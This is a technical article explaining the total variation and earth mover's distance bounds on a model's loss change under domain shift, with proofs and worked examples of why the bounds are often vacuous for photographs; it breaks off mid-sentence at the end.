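# Bounding a model's performance loss under domain shift with total variation and earth mover's distances, and why the bounds are often vacuous

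## What the bounds claim: one model, two distributions, and the gap in expected loss

Domain shift (or distribution shift) is a difference between the data people test a model on and the data they later apply it to. Accuracy usually falls after such a change, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. Two short inequalities from probability theory limit how far the average loss can move, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction. The first applies to any loss with a known maximum and uses the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events. The second applies to a loss that changes gradually as the input changes. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Both inequalities are correct and not hard to prove, but for photographs they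 tend to give a limit too high to exclude anything.

In *Robustness in train and test time*, notes on a session of Boaz Barak's 2021 seminar, Praneeth Vepakomma writes that distances like these can bound the effect of a shift if the loss is bounded and its Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the loss can change) is known. Without care, however, the bounds come out "too large or close to vacuous". For example, photographs of dogs in a forest are a huge distance from photographs of dogs on roads because so many pixels differ, even though the important ones may not.

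To put some numbers on this, suppose a classifier labels each photograph "dog" or "no dog". Its makers test it on photographs from forests, where it gets 5% wrong. Now they want to run it on photographs from roads, and nobody has labelled any of those. (The 5% is invented, as are the other figures for this classifier.)

### The quantities involved

The source distribution P covers every forest photograph that could have appeared in the test, with its correct label and its probability of appearing. The target distribution Q does the same for road photographs. A test set is only a sample from P. With 10,000 test photographs, the measured rate of 5% will usually be within half a percentage point of the true rate, and the two inequalities ignore this sampling error.

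The expected loss is the average loss of one fixed model over a distribution. For a model f, a loss ℓ and labelled photographs (x, y), the expected loss on the source is

R_P = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

and R_Q is the same average over the target. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, call this quantity the true risk. With the 0–1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it is simply the error rate, so here R_P = 0.05. The loss gap is |R_Q − R_P|. If the classifier turns out to get 12% wrong on roads, the gap is 0.07.

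The loss bound M is the largest value the loss can take, when its smallest is 0. For the 0–1 loss, M = 1. Cross-entropy, the loss with which most classifiers train, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, and it has no largest value, because that probability can come as close to zero as one likes. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, suggest clipping the model's raw scores to get around this. With two labels and scores held between −10 and 10, the worst case gives −10 to the right label and 10 to the wrong one, for a loss of about 20. (Their own formula would put M at about 10.7, which is too low.)

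A ground distance defines how far apart two individual inputs are. For photographs, the obvious choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values. For example, two four-pixel pictures that differ by 0.5 in every pixel are a distance of 1 apart.

Given a ground distance, the Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that the losses at any two inputs with the same label differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L = 0.02, two photographs with the same label that lie 10 units apart have losses within 0.2 of each other. The condition covers every pair of inputs, including pictures of static that no camera would produce. The 0–1 loss has no finite L because it jumps between 0 and 1 wherever a slight change to the picture flips the predicted label, so the earth mover's inequality requires a smoother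 loss.

### The two inequalities

The claims themselves fit on two lines:

loss gap ≤ M · TV(P, Q)

loss gap ≤ L · W1(P, Q)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. If 80% of forest photographs are mostly green and only 10% of road photographs are, TV is at least 0.7. It may be higher, because the probabilities of some other event may differ more. The earth mover's distance, W1, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. If changing each forest picture by 3 units could turn the forest population into the road population, W1 would be at most 3.

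So with the 0–1 loss and a TV of 0.03, the same classifier's error on roads cannot exceed 8%. With L = 0.02 and W1 = 3, its expected loss can rise by at most 0.06. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) derives both inequalities, but it defines total variation distance as twice the usual value, so its first bound is twice as loose as it could be. The lecture also separates evaluation (finding out how a given model does on Q) from learning (choosing a model that will do well on Q), and recommends bounds of this kind only for evaluation.

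The choice of loss determines M, which requires no further calculation. L depends on both the loss and the model. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) splits L into a constant for the loss, calculated from its formula, and a constant for the network, obtained from its parameters or from a verifier (a program that computes limits on a network's outputs that hold for every input in some region). The product of the two constants may well exceed the true L, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

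The distance between P and Q is harder to determine because the makers of the classifier never see all of Q. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow an engineer either to fix in advance how large a shift the system should withstand or to compute an upper confidence limit on the distance from samples of both populations. According to the University of Pennsylvania lecture, total variation is harder to estimate than earth mover's distance.

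In both inequalities, P and Q are distributions of labelled photographs, but the road photographs have no labels. In practice, people compute a distance between the distributions of photographs alone and assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of pictures changes while the probability of each label given the picture stays the same. For example, a picture of a husky would be labelled a dog in both distributions. If the people who label road photographs took huskies for wolves, this assumption would fail even if the pictures were the same. Covariate shift is enough to justify using the distance computed without labels in the total variation inequality. The earth mover's inequality also requires that the label probabilities do not change abruptly between neighbouring pictures.

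### Why anyone wants a limit without labels

If the road photographs came with labels, the makers would not need a domain-shift bound. They could get a better answer than most such bounds give by running the classifier on 500 randomly chosen photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages of bounded quantities), they would then know the target error to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence.

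But target labels are often unavailable. Redko and colleagues describe domain adaptation, the field where most of this theory was developed, as the case of abundant labelled data from the source and few or no labels from the target. Their example is a spam filter trained on a corporate mailbox and then used on the same person's private mail. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) give a more serious example in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, where a classifier trained on one hospital's data is used at another. If the second hospital used the classifier while waiting for labels to accumulate, patients would be exposed to its errors in the meantime. Breitholtz and Johansson argue that people would require a guarantee of performance before accepting deployment in such a setting.

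Bounding the target loss without target labels requires an assumption about those labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model returns a set of possible labels. It finds that if the shift may take any form, we can use unlabelled target inputs to describe how the features moved, but not to certify the quantities that depend on labels. We can certify those with an audit that uses labelled target data. Breitholtz and Johansson call covariate shift a strong assumption that nobody can verify statistically. Anyone who uses a bound computed from unlabelled photographs relies on covariate shift or a similar assumption.

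Theorists still work on such bounds despite these problems. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of shift, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the two usual assumptions that the loss lies between 0 and M and is L-Lipschitz in the data.

### Guarantees, estimates and rankings

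If its conditions hold, a bound of this kind guarantees a maximum target loss for each particular shift, not just for most shifts. An estimate is usually close to the target loss but may be above or below it. A ranking orders several shifts by severity without giving an error rate for any of them. Evidence that a method succeeds at one of these tasks is often no evidence that it succeeds at another.

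In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) compared several methods that predict a network's accuracy from unlabelled target data. The predictions were accurate on average over many shifts, but for a fair number of individual shifts they were much too high, and the overestimate grew as the true accuracy fell. For the road photographs, an estimate would therefore be least reliable when accuracy has dropped sharply, which is when the makers most need to know.

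A result can also be called a guarantee when it is only an estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg's method computes an upper bound on target error by searching for another classifier that agrees with the original on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poor search finds too little disagreement, which makes the computed bound too low, possibly below the true error.

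The Lipschitz constant L has a similar problem in the work of Anjidani and colleagues, who study what happens when a model trained on shifted data replaces an older one. The true L is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, which they consider intractable to compute, so they measure the slope at a set of held-out examples and use a high percentile, such as the 99th. Their theorem requires this percentile to be at least as large as L. But a percentile of observed slopes cannot exceed the steepest slope, so the condition holds only if the two are equal. Without that guarantee, the result still seems to be a decent diagnostic. On their synthetic and image benchmarks it rises and falls with the true change in performance, which supports using it for ranking.

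Predicted error rates can all be wrong and still rank datasets correctly, which is useful. Suppose the classifier's true error is 8% on roads, 15% on beaches and 30% in snow. Scores of 2, 5 and 40 would put the three settings in the right order, so someone with time to label only one new collection would know to start with the snow. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) evaluates its predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also uses rank correlation, but to order different models on one unlabelled dataset.

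### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it is at least as large as the largest possible loss gap. With the error rate as the loss and a source error of 5%, the gap can be at most 0.95, because the error on roads can't exceed 100%. A bound of 0.95 or more is therefore vacuous, since it allows any road error up to 100%. For another loss with a known maximum M, the gap can be at most M − R_P, and a bound of that size or larger doesn't limit the target loss to anything below M.

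A wide range of bounds below that threshold rule out some error rates but are still too loose to be useful. A bound of 0.5 allows an error of 55% on roads, which is worse than tossing a coin for each photograph. A bound of 0.02 caps the error at 7%, which the makers could use to make a decision.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of the whole bound. They then computed four related bounds for neural networks, on a digit-recognition task and an X-ray task that satisfied covariate shift by design. All four were vacuous on both tasks, but some became tight when part of the training data was used to sharpen the analysis. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for learning from a finite sample, particularly where these interacted with the measures of shift, so the results don't show whether the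 distances between distributions would make the bounds vacuous on their own. M · TV and L · W1 contain no finite-sample terms, so if they are vacuous, the cause is their own factors.

A vacuous bound can still rank shifts correctly. Bounds of 3, 8 and 50 on the error rate for roads, beaches and snow are in the right order, but all three are useless as limits because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A strong correlation between a bound and measured accuracy therefore does not make the bound a useful guarantee.

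*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains why both bounds are too loose to be useful for deep networks on photographs. The Lipschitz constant in the earth mover's bound becomes extremely large, and the total variation distance is 1 whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common.

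## The total variation bound and why it reaches its maximum so easily

The total variation bound has a short proof. Write p and q for the probability densities of P and Q over labelled photographs. Both expected losses average the same function ℓ, so their difference is

R_Q − R_P = ∫ ℓ · (q − p).

We can split q − p into the excess of q over p where q is larger and the excess of p over q where p is larger. Each density integrates to 1, so the two excesses have the same total. That total is TV(P, Q), because the event on which P and Q differ most contains exactly the photographs with q > p. Adding a photograph with q < p, or leaving out one with q > p, would shrink the difference.

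The loss is at most M where q is larger and at least 0 where p is larger. So the first excess can add at most M · TV to the difference, and the second can add nothing:

R_Q − R_P ≤ M · TV(P, Q).

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on R_P − R_Q, which completes the proof.

### An example with three kinds of photograph

Suppose that there are only three kinds of photograph, which differ in the ground under the dog, and that photographs from forests and roads differ only in how often each kind appears.

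| Ground | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Gravel | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tarmac | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The expected loss is 0.025 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.095 on P and 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.17 on Q, so the loss gap is 0.075. Q exceeds P only on tarmac, by 0.3, so TV = 0.3. With M = 1 the bound is also 0.3, which is four times the gap.

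The factor of four arises because the bound overstates the effect of each changed photograph. Going from forests to roads swaps 30% of the photographs from grass to tarmac, and each swap raises the loss by 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 on average. The bound ignores both of these losses and counts an increase of 1 for every swap, as if the classifier were always right on grass and always wrong on tarmac.

A classifier could get every tarmac photograph wrong and all the others right. Its error would then be 10% on P and 40% on Q, and the gap would equal the bound. The gap also equals the bound for any loss that is M where q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else. A tighter bound therefore requires some knowledge of where the model makes its mistakes, in addition to M and TV.

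The doubled total variation in the University of Pennsylvania lecture is ∫ |q − p|, which adds the two excesses and gives 0.6 in this example instead of 0.3. Ding's *Empirical Lipschitz Variational TVD Estimator and Applications to Quantifying Distribution Shift* uses the same definition. Enabe and Provasi's *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a more general inequality about reweighted data. With all the weights set to 1, it limits the loss gap to the largest absolute loss times the same integral. The paper allows negative losses, and the extra factor of two is necessary for a loss that can lie anywhere between −M and M. For a loss between 0 and M, the factor only makes the bound twice as large, so a total variation that can reach 2 can be halved before it is multiplied by M.

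### What a domain classifier proves

A domain classifier gives a simple way to show that TV is large. Mix equal numbers of forest and road photographs, train a network to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy a on photographs it has not seen. If A is the set of photographs that it labels "road", then

a = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

The difference Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV, so

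TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1.

In the earlier example, 80% of forest photographs and 10% of road photographs were mostly green. Guessing "forest" for the green ones and "road" for the rest is right 85% of the time, which proves that TV is at least 0.7. If a network can tell the two domains apart with 95% accuracy, the bound is at least 0.9 · M. For the dog classifier, which has a 5% error in forests, the bound then allows a 95% error on roads. At 97.5% accuracy, it allows a 100% error and is therefore vacuous. The domain classifier uses only the pictures, but the result also holds for labelled photographs, since a classifier can ignore the labels.

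A bound of 0.02 requires a TV of 0.02, which would mean that no classifier could tell forest from road with more than 51% accuracy. Forest and road are too easy to tell apart for the TV to be that small.

If a domain classifier fails to separate the two domains, that proves little about the size of the shift, because a better classifier might succeed. In the University of Pennsylvania lecture, low accuracy indicates a small shift only if the classifier is assumed to have "sufficient capacity".

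### How easily networks tell collections apart

Researchers have been running this test on image collections since 2011, though their aim was to learn how well the collections represent the visual world. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets. It identified the right dataset 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only the cars, cropped from the images in five datasets, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. For example, Caltech's cars mostly faced sideways, and ImageNet had unusually many racing cars.

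Most of these experiments involve more than two collections, so 2a − 1 doesn't apply. The right conversion for K collections in equal numbers isn't much harder. For two collections i and j, consider the event that the classifier answers "i". Its probability under i minus its probability under j cannot exceed the TV between them. Averaged over all ordered pairs, the first probability is a and the second is (1 − a)/(K − 1), because the errors from each collection are spread over K − 1 wrong answers. So

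average TV between pairs ≥ a − (1 − a)/(K − 1) = (K · a − 1)/(K − 1).

With K = 2 this is 2a − 1 again. Individual pairs can fall below the average.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and six much larger collections, which they chose for their size and variety. They trained on a million images from each. They also ran the experiment on the ImageNet validation set and ImageNetV2, a later test set whose makers tried to copy the original collection process exactly. These two sets ought to be very hard to separate, and Liu and He had only 8,000 training images from each.

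In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They tried to remove obvious clues to which collection an image came from. They gave every image the same compression and size, cropped it to the lungs, and put black patches over the top corners, where the machines tend to leave marks. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

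| Collections | Number | Accuracy | Average TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-recognition datasets (Torralba and Efros) | 12 | 39% | 0.33 |
| Cars cut out of their photographs (Torralba and Efros) | 5 | 61% | 0.51 |
| CC, DataComp, LAION (Liu and He) | 3 | 62.8% | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, ImageNetV2 (Liu and He) | 2 | 81.8% | 0.64 |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp (Liu and He) | 3 | 84.7% | 0.77 |
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet (Liu and He) | 3 | 92.7% | 0.89 |
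| Chest X-rays (Dack and Dai) | 4 | 99.28% | 0.99 |

The last column comes from the conversion above and ignores sampling error in the accuracies. None of these experiments compares dogs in forests with dogs on roads, but those are probably easier to separate than ImageNet and its imitation. Even for ImageNet and its imitation, the total variation bound allows the error rate to rise by 64 percentage points. For an average pair of X-ray collections, the bound is vacuous for a classifier with a 5% error rate.

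These limits also depend on who or what does the sorting. Liu and He asked 20 machine-learning researchers to sort images from YFCC, CC and DataComp by collection. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, which implies a TV of at least 0.18. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the same images, which raises the limit to 0.59. Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. The true TV was the same throughout, and it may well be higher than any of these limits.

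The accuracy has to be measured on unseen images. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from one collection, so the sets had no systematic differences. When the training sets were small enough, the network still reached 100% accuracy on them by memorising the images, but it got about 33% on new images, the same as guessing.

### Differences that don't matter to the model

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) studied which features of an image identify the dataset it came from. They removed most of the information from images in YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained a new classifier on what was left. With the full images and a shorter training run than Liu and He's, accuracy was 82.0%. It was 73.2% with object outlines, 63.8% with one-sentence captions written by another model, and 48.5% with only the average colour of each image. Processing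 an image can't increase total variation, so each result also sets a lower limit for the original images. Average colour alone, which is three numbers per image, puts the average TV at 0.23 or more.

There is some dispute about what the classifiers pick up from full images. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the accuracy comes from image resolution. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. Classifiers did well even on computer-generated patterns without meaningful content. When the researchers grouped real images by content, using features from a network trained without labels, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance.

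The captions suggest that content differs too, since a caption is unlikely to carry traces of resizing. Grouping could easily miss this difference if the images vary more in other ways. But this disagreement doesn't affect the bound, because total variation counts a trace of resizing as fully as a change of scenery. If the road camera printed the date in the corner of every photograph and the forest camera did not, total variation would be 1, even if the dog classifier ignored that corner.

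### How dimension inflates total variation

Small differences add up over many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that under P these numbers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that Q is the same except that every mean is 0.01 higher. If the standard deviation were 60 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, each mean would rise by 0.6, which nobody would notice.

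For a single pixel value, TV is about 0.004. But a domain classifier can average all 150,528 values, and most of the random variation cancels out. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

Δ = 0.01 · √150,528 ≈ 3.88.

The best classifier puts its threshold halfway between them and is right with probability Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives

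TV = 2Φ(3.88/2) − 1 ≈ 0.95.

A change too small to see therefore raises the bound to 0.95 · M. Doubling the image's height and width doubles Δ and raises TV to about 0.9999.

Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, and neighbouring ones usually have similar values. Photographs therefore already differ a lot in overall brightness, so a small change in brightness is much harder to detect than in this example. A faint regular pattern in the fine detail is easier to detect, because neighbouring pixels normally differ so little. This is consistent with the results of Zeng and colleagues, in which a classifier that saw only fine detail reached 79.2% and one that saw only coarse structure reached 70.4%.

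### Why samples cannot give an upper limit

A domain classifier gives a lower bound on TV, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. No finite sample can provide a useful upper bound without further assumptions.

Suppose that P is continuous, so that it gives probability 0 to any particular image. Someone draws a trillion images from P and stores them in a list, and Q picks images at random from that list. Then TV = 1, because Q always produces an image from the list and P almost never does. In a sample of 10,000 images from Q, the chance that any image appears twice is about 1 in 20,000, and without a repeat the sample looks just like 10,000 fresh draws from P. A method that uses only samples must therefore give nearly the same answer here as when Q is P and TV is 0. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the list could always be longer.

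Assuming that the densities are smooth would rule out such lists, but it is hard to say how smooth the density of photographs is. Another approach is to estimate TV from the domain classifier's probabilities. The University of Pennsylvania lecture shows that an ideal domain classifier gives each image the probability r = p/(p + q) of coming from P. The average of |2r − 1| over the balanced mixture is then exactly TV. A trained network gives only an estimate, and an overconfident one whose probabilities are all near 0 or 1 would give a TV near 1 even if it were guessing.

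### The theorem of Ben-David and co-authors

Total variation entered the theory of domain adaptation through papers by Shai Ben-David and co-authors in 2006 and 2010. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, state their theorem for two labels and the 0–1 loss:

target error ≤ source error + label term + TV(P, Q).

Here P and Q are distributions of images without their labels, and the label term accounts for any difference in correct labels between the two domains. The rest of the bound is the inequality proved above with M = 1.

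Suppose we choose the classifier with the lowest error on source data. The theorem also leads to a bound on how much worse this classifier does on the target than the best one we could have chosen. In Feng and Tian's version, the bound includes TV and the label term twice each, plus a term for learning from a finite sample. Both appear twice because we compare source with target once for the classifier we chose and once for the best one. A TV of 0.5 is therefore enough to make the bound vacuous.

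Feng and Tian point out that TV is looser than necessary for the proof, because it covers every possible event. The proof involves only events on which some available classifier could be wrong. A date stamp in the corner separates forest photographs from road photographs perfectly, but a reasonable dog classifier won't make its mistakes on exactly the stamped ones. The 2010 paper therefore also gives a bound with a smaller distance, defined using only events on which two of the available classifiers disagree.

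Ding relaxes total variation in another way, by requiring smoothness. He defines total variation without the usual factor of 1/2, as the largest difference between the averages of a function f under P and under Q, where f can take any values between −1 and 1. He then also requires f to have a Lipschitz constant of at most some chosen number l. The result never exceeds his total variation, and it can be much smaller if P and Q differ only by slight changes in the inputs, because a smooth function's value changes little when its input changes slightly.

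This also bounds the loss gap. If a loss ℓ lies between 0 and M and has Lipschitz constant L, then 2ℓ/M − 1 lies between −1 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 2L/M. So the gap is at most M/2 times Ding's distance with l = 2L/M, and this bound never exceeds M · TV.

Ding estimates the distance from two samples by giving each data point a value between −1 and 1. The values of two points may differ by at most l times the distance between them, and a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation) finds the values that separate the samples most. The estimate converges to the true distance as the samples grow, but for photographs this could require far more images than anyone has. If all the sampled photographs are at least M/L apart, the limit on differences between values has no effect, and the estimate is 2, its maximum, even if P and Q are identical.

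## The earth mover's bound for Lipschitz losses

Unlike total variation, the earth mover's distance accounts for how far apart two photographs are. This is useful if the loss changes only slightly when the photograph changes slightly.

For now, let the loss ℓ(x) depend only on the photograph x, so we don't have to decide how far apart two identical photographs with different labels are. Villani's *Optimal Transport* (2009) calls a function C-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most C.

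### Transport plans

A transport plan π specifies how much probability, π(x, x′), moves from each input x in P to each input x′ in Q. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at x′ must add up to Q(x′). Some probability may stay where it is. Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, describe a plan as a randomised policy for shipping material, in which each location has its own probabilities for where the next load goes.

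If d is the ground distance, a plan moves probability over an average distance of

Σ π(x, x′) · d(x, x′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. W1(P, Q) is the smallest value of this average over all plans. (With infinitely many inputs, the sum becomes an integral.)

In the example with grass, gravel and tarmac, treat each kind of ground as a single image, and place the three images at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. P gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Q gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Here are three of the possible plans:

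| Plan | What moves | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 from grass to tarmac | 0.6 |
| Stepwise | 0.3 from grass to gravel and 0.3 from gravel to tarmac | 0.6 |
| Random | Every image from P goes to an independent draw from Q | 0.92 |

No plan does better than 0.6. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, state that for inputs on a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Here they equal 0.5 and 0.2 between 0 and 1, and 0.9 and 0.6 between 1 and 2. The gap is 0.3 over a total length of 2, so W1 = 0.6.

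### Proof of the bound

Take any transport plan. The amounts leaving each x add up to P(x), so averaging ℓ(x) over the plan gives R_P. In the same way, averaging ℓ(x′) gives R_Q. Therefore

R_Q − R_P = Σ π(x, x′) · (ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)).

By the Lipschitz condition, each difference in loss is at most L · d(x, x′) in size, so

loss gap ≤ L · Σ π(x, x′) · d(x, x′).

This holds for every plan, including the one that minimizes the sum. That minimum is W1(P, Q), so the loss gap is at most L · W1(P, Q).

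The losses in the example are 0.05 on grass, 0.1 on gravel and 0.3 on tarmac. The loss rises by 0.05 from grass to gravel and by 0.2 from gravel to tarmac, each a distance of one unit, so L = 0.2. The earth mover's bound is then 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12. The true gap is 0.075, and the total variation bound with M = 1 is 0.3.

The stepwise plan shows where the remaining slack comes from. Moving 0.3 of the probability from grass to gravel raises the expected loss by 0.015, and moving 0.3 from gravel to tarmac raises it by 0.06. The bound allows 0.06 for each move because it uses L, the loss's steepest slope anywhere, even where the loss is nearly flat.

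Any plan gives a valid bound, but a plan with a larger average distance gives a looser one. The random plan, for example, gives 0.2 · 0.92 = 0.184. If we know what change turned the source photographs into the target photographs, such as a fixed change of contrast, that change is also a plan, and we can use its average distance in place of W1 in the bound.

Sometimes an engineer knows only that W1 is at most some number ϱ. Lee and Raginsky consider the worst expected loss over all distributions within ϱ of P. For an L-Lipschitz loss, they show that this worst case exceeds the expected loss on any distribution Q in that range by at most 2Lϱ. The factor of 2 arises because Q and the worst distribution can each be ϱ from P, and so up to 2ϱ from each other. With L = 0.02 and ϱ = 3, the worst case overstates the expected loss on the actual target by at most 0.12.

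Lee and Raginsky also describe a loss that is not Lipschitz, to show how badly the bound can fail without this condition. P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is 0 below 1 and jumps to a higher value, say 1, at 1. Suppose the shift moves the top tenth of the inputs, those between 0.9 and 1, up to exactly 1. They move by 0.05 on average, so W1 is 0.005, while the expected loss rises from 0 to 0.1, which is 20 times W1. If only the top hundredth moves, the ratio is 200, and it keeps growing as the shift gets smaller, so no constant L makes the bound hold.

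### Duality, and why the bound cannot be smaller

According to the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the search for the cheapest plan has the same answer as a search over functions:

W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz h of (E_Q[h] − E_P[h]).

The University of Pennsylvania lecture defines W1 this way, so the bound on the loss gap follows immediately, because ℓ/L is one of the functions h. If we instead define W1 by transport plans, we have already proved the half of the theorem which says that no 1-Lipschitz function has a gap larger than W1. The other half requires a function whose gap is as large as W1.

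With finitely many images, we can construct one from a cheapest plan. Choose a starting image, and let h(x) be the lowest cost of a route from there to x, under two rules:

- A step from any image a to any image b costs d(a, b).
- If the plan moves probability from x to x′, a step back from x′ to x costs −d(x, x′), because it cancels some of that transport.

No route can return to its starting point at a negative total cost, because we could then lower the plan's cost by changing it along that route. The lowest costs therefore exist. Any route to a can continue to b, so h(b) is at most h(a) + d(a, b), which makes h 1-Lipschitz. Where the plan moves probability from x to x′, a route to x′ can also step back to x, so h(x) is at most h(x′) − d(x, x′). Thus h rises by the full distance wherever the plan moves probability, and its average rises by exactly W1.

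In the example, starting from grass gives h = 0 on grass, 1 on gravel and 2 on tarmac. The average of h is 0.6 under P and 1.2 under Q, and the difference of 0.6 is W1. Multiplying h by 0.2 gives a loss with the same Lipschitz constant as the classifier's loss. The gap for this new loss is 0.12, which equals the bound.

Some L-Lipschitz loss always attains the bound. (We may have to add a constant to make it non-negative, but this doesn't affect the gap.) Someone who knows only L, P and Q therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than L · W1 without knowing more about the loss.

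Duality also helps check a claimed value of W1. Any plan gives an upper bound on W1, and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. If the two bounds agree, as they do at 0.6 in the example, the plan is optimal. Thickstun's *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* describes another use in the Wasserstein GAN, a method of training image generators. Computing W1 directly from plans was intractable there, so its designers maximised over 1-Lipschitz functions instead.

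### How the two distances are related

Total variation is the earth mover's distance we get when any two different inputs are at distance 1, however similar they look. The distance between P and Q is then the least amount of probability we must move to turn one into the other. We can leave in place everything that P and Q have in common and move only the excess, which is TV(P, Q). Gibbs and Su state the same fact in terms of random draws. If we draw one input from P and one from Q so that they coincide as often as possible, TV is the probability that they differ.

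With this ground distance, the Lipschitz constant L of a loss is its largest value minus its smallest, which is at most M. The bound L · W1 is then at most M · TV. So the total variation bound is the earth mover's bound for a ground distance that treats all distinct points as equally far apart.

For other ground distances on a finite set of inputs, Gibbs and Su prove that

smallest distance · TV ≤ W1 ≤ diameter · TV,

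where the smallest distance is between two different inputs and the diameter is the largest distance between any two. The proof uses the fact that probability which moves at all must travel at least the smallest distance and at most the diameter. In the example, the smallest distance is 1 and the diameter is 2, so W1 must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. It equals the upper limit because the direct plan moves all the excess from one end of the line to the other.

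The upper inequality also holds for infinitely many inputs if the diameter is finite. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025), a paper on game theory, uses it to turn limits on total variation into limits on W1.

Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lies between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255. The smallest Euclidean distance between two different images is then 1/255, or about 0.004, and the diameter is √150,528, or about 388. If TV is 0.5, the two inequalities only place W1 between about 0.002 and 194, so knowing one distance barely narrows down the other.

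W1 can be tiny even when TV is 1. Gibbs and Su give the example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. If the points are ε apart, W1 = ε, but TV is 1 unless they coincide. Something similar would happen if P consisted of photographs with exact, continuously varying brightness values, and Q of the same photographs rounded to 256 levels. P gives probability 0 to the set of rounded images, so TV = 1 and the total variation bound is vacuous. But rounding changes each value by at most 1/510, so W1 is at most 388/510, or about 0.76. With L = 0.02, the expected loss changes by at most about 0.015.

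According to the University of Pennsylvania lecture, the advantage of bounds based on W1 is that they can handle distributions that don't overlap, and the disadvantage is that they need an extra assumption, such as a Lipschitz condition.

In the earlier example of a faint brightness change, adding 0.01 standard deviations to every value moves each image by 0.01 · √150,528, or about 3.88. No transport plan can have a smaller average distance, because the sum of all the values divided by √150,528 is a 1-Lipschitz function whose average also rises by 3.88. The earth mover's distance is therefore about 3.88. If L were 0.02 in these units, the bound would be 0.078, compared with 0.95 · M from total variation.

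Dimension affects the earth mover's distance too. Doubling the image's height and width doubles W1 to 7.76, and the bound also doubles unless L falls. Total variation never exceeds 1, but W1 has no such limit.

Total variation gives the better bound when a small share of the inputs moves a long way. Gibbs and Su cite an example by Dudley in which P puts all its probability on 0, while Q puts 1/n of it on n and leaves the rest at 0. Then TV = 1/n, but W1 = 1 for every n. With n = 1,000, for instance, a sensor that should read 0 might return 1,000 once in a thousand readings. If M = 1 and L = 0.02, the total variation bound is 0.001 and the earth mover's bound is 0.02.

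L · W1 is smaller than M · TV when W1/TV is smaller than M/L. The ratio M/L is the shortest distance over which the loss could rise from 0 to M. In the example with three images, W1/TV is 2 and M/L is 5, so the earth mover's bound is smaller.

### Combining the two bounds

There is no need to choose between the two bounds. When a plan pairs x with x′, the two losses differ by at most L · d(x, x′), and also by at most M, because both lie between 0 and M. We can therefore use whichever limit is smaller for each pair separately. The proof is otherwise the same as before and gives

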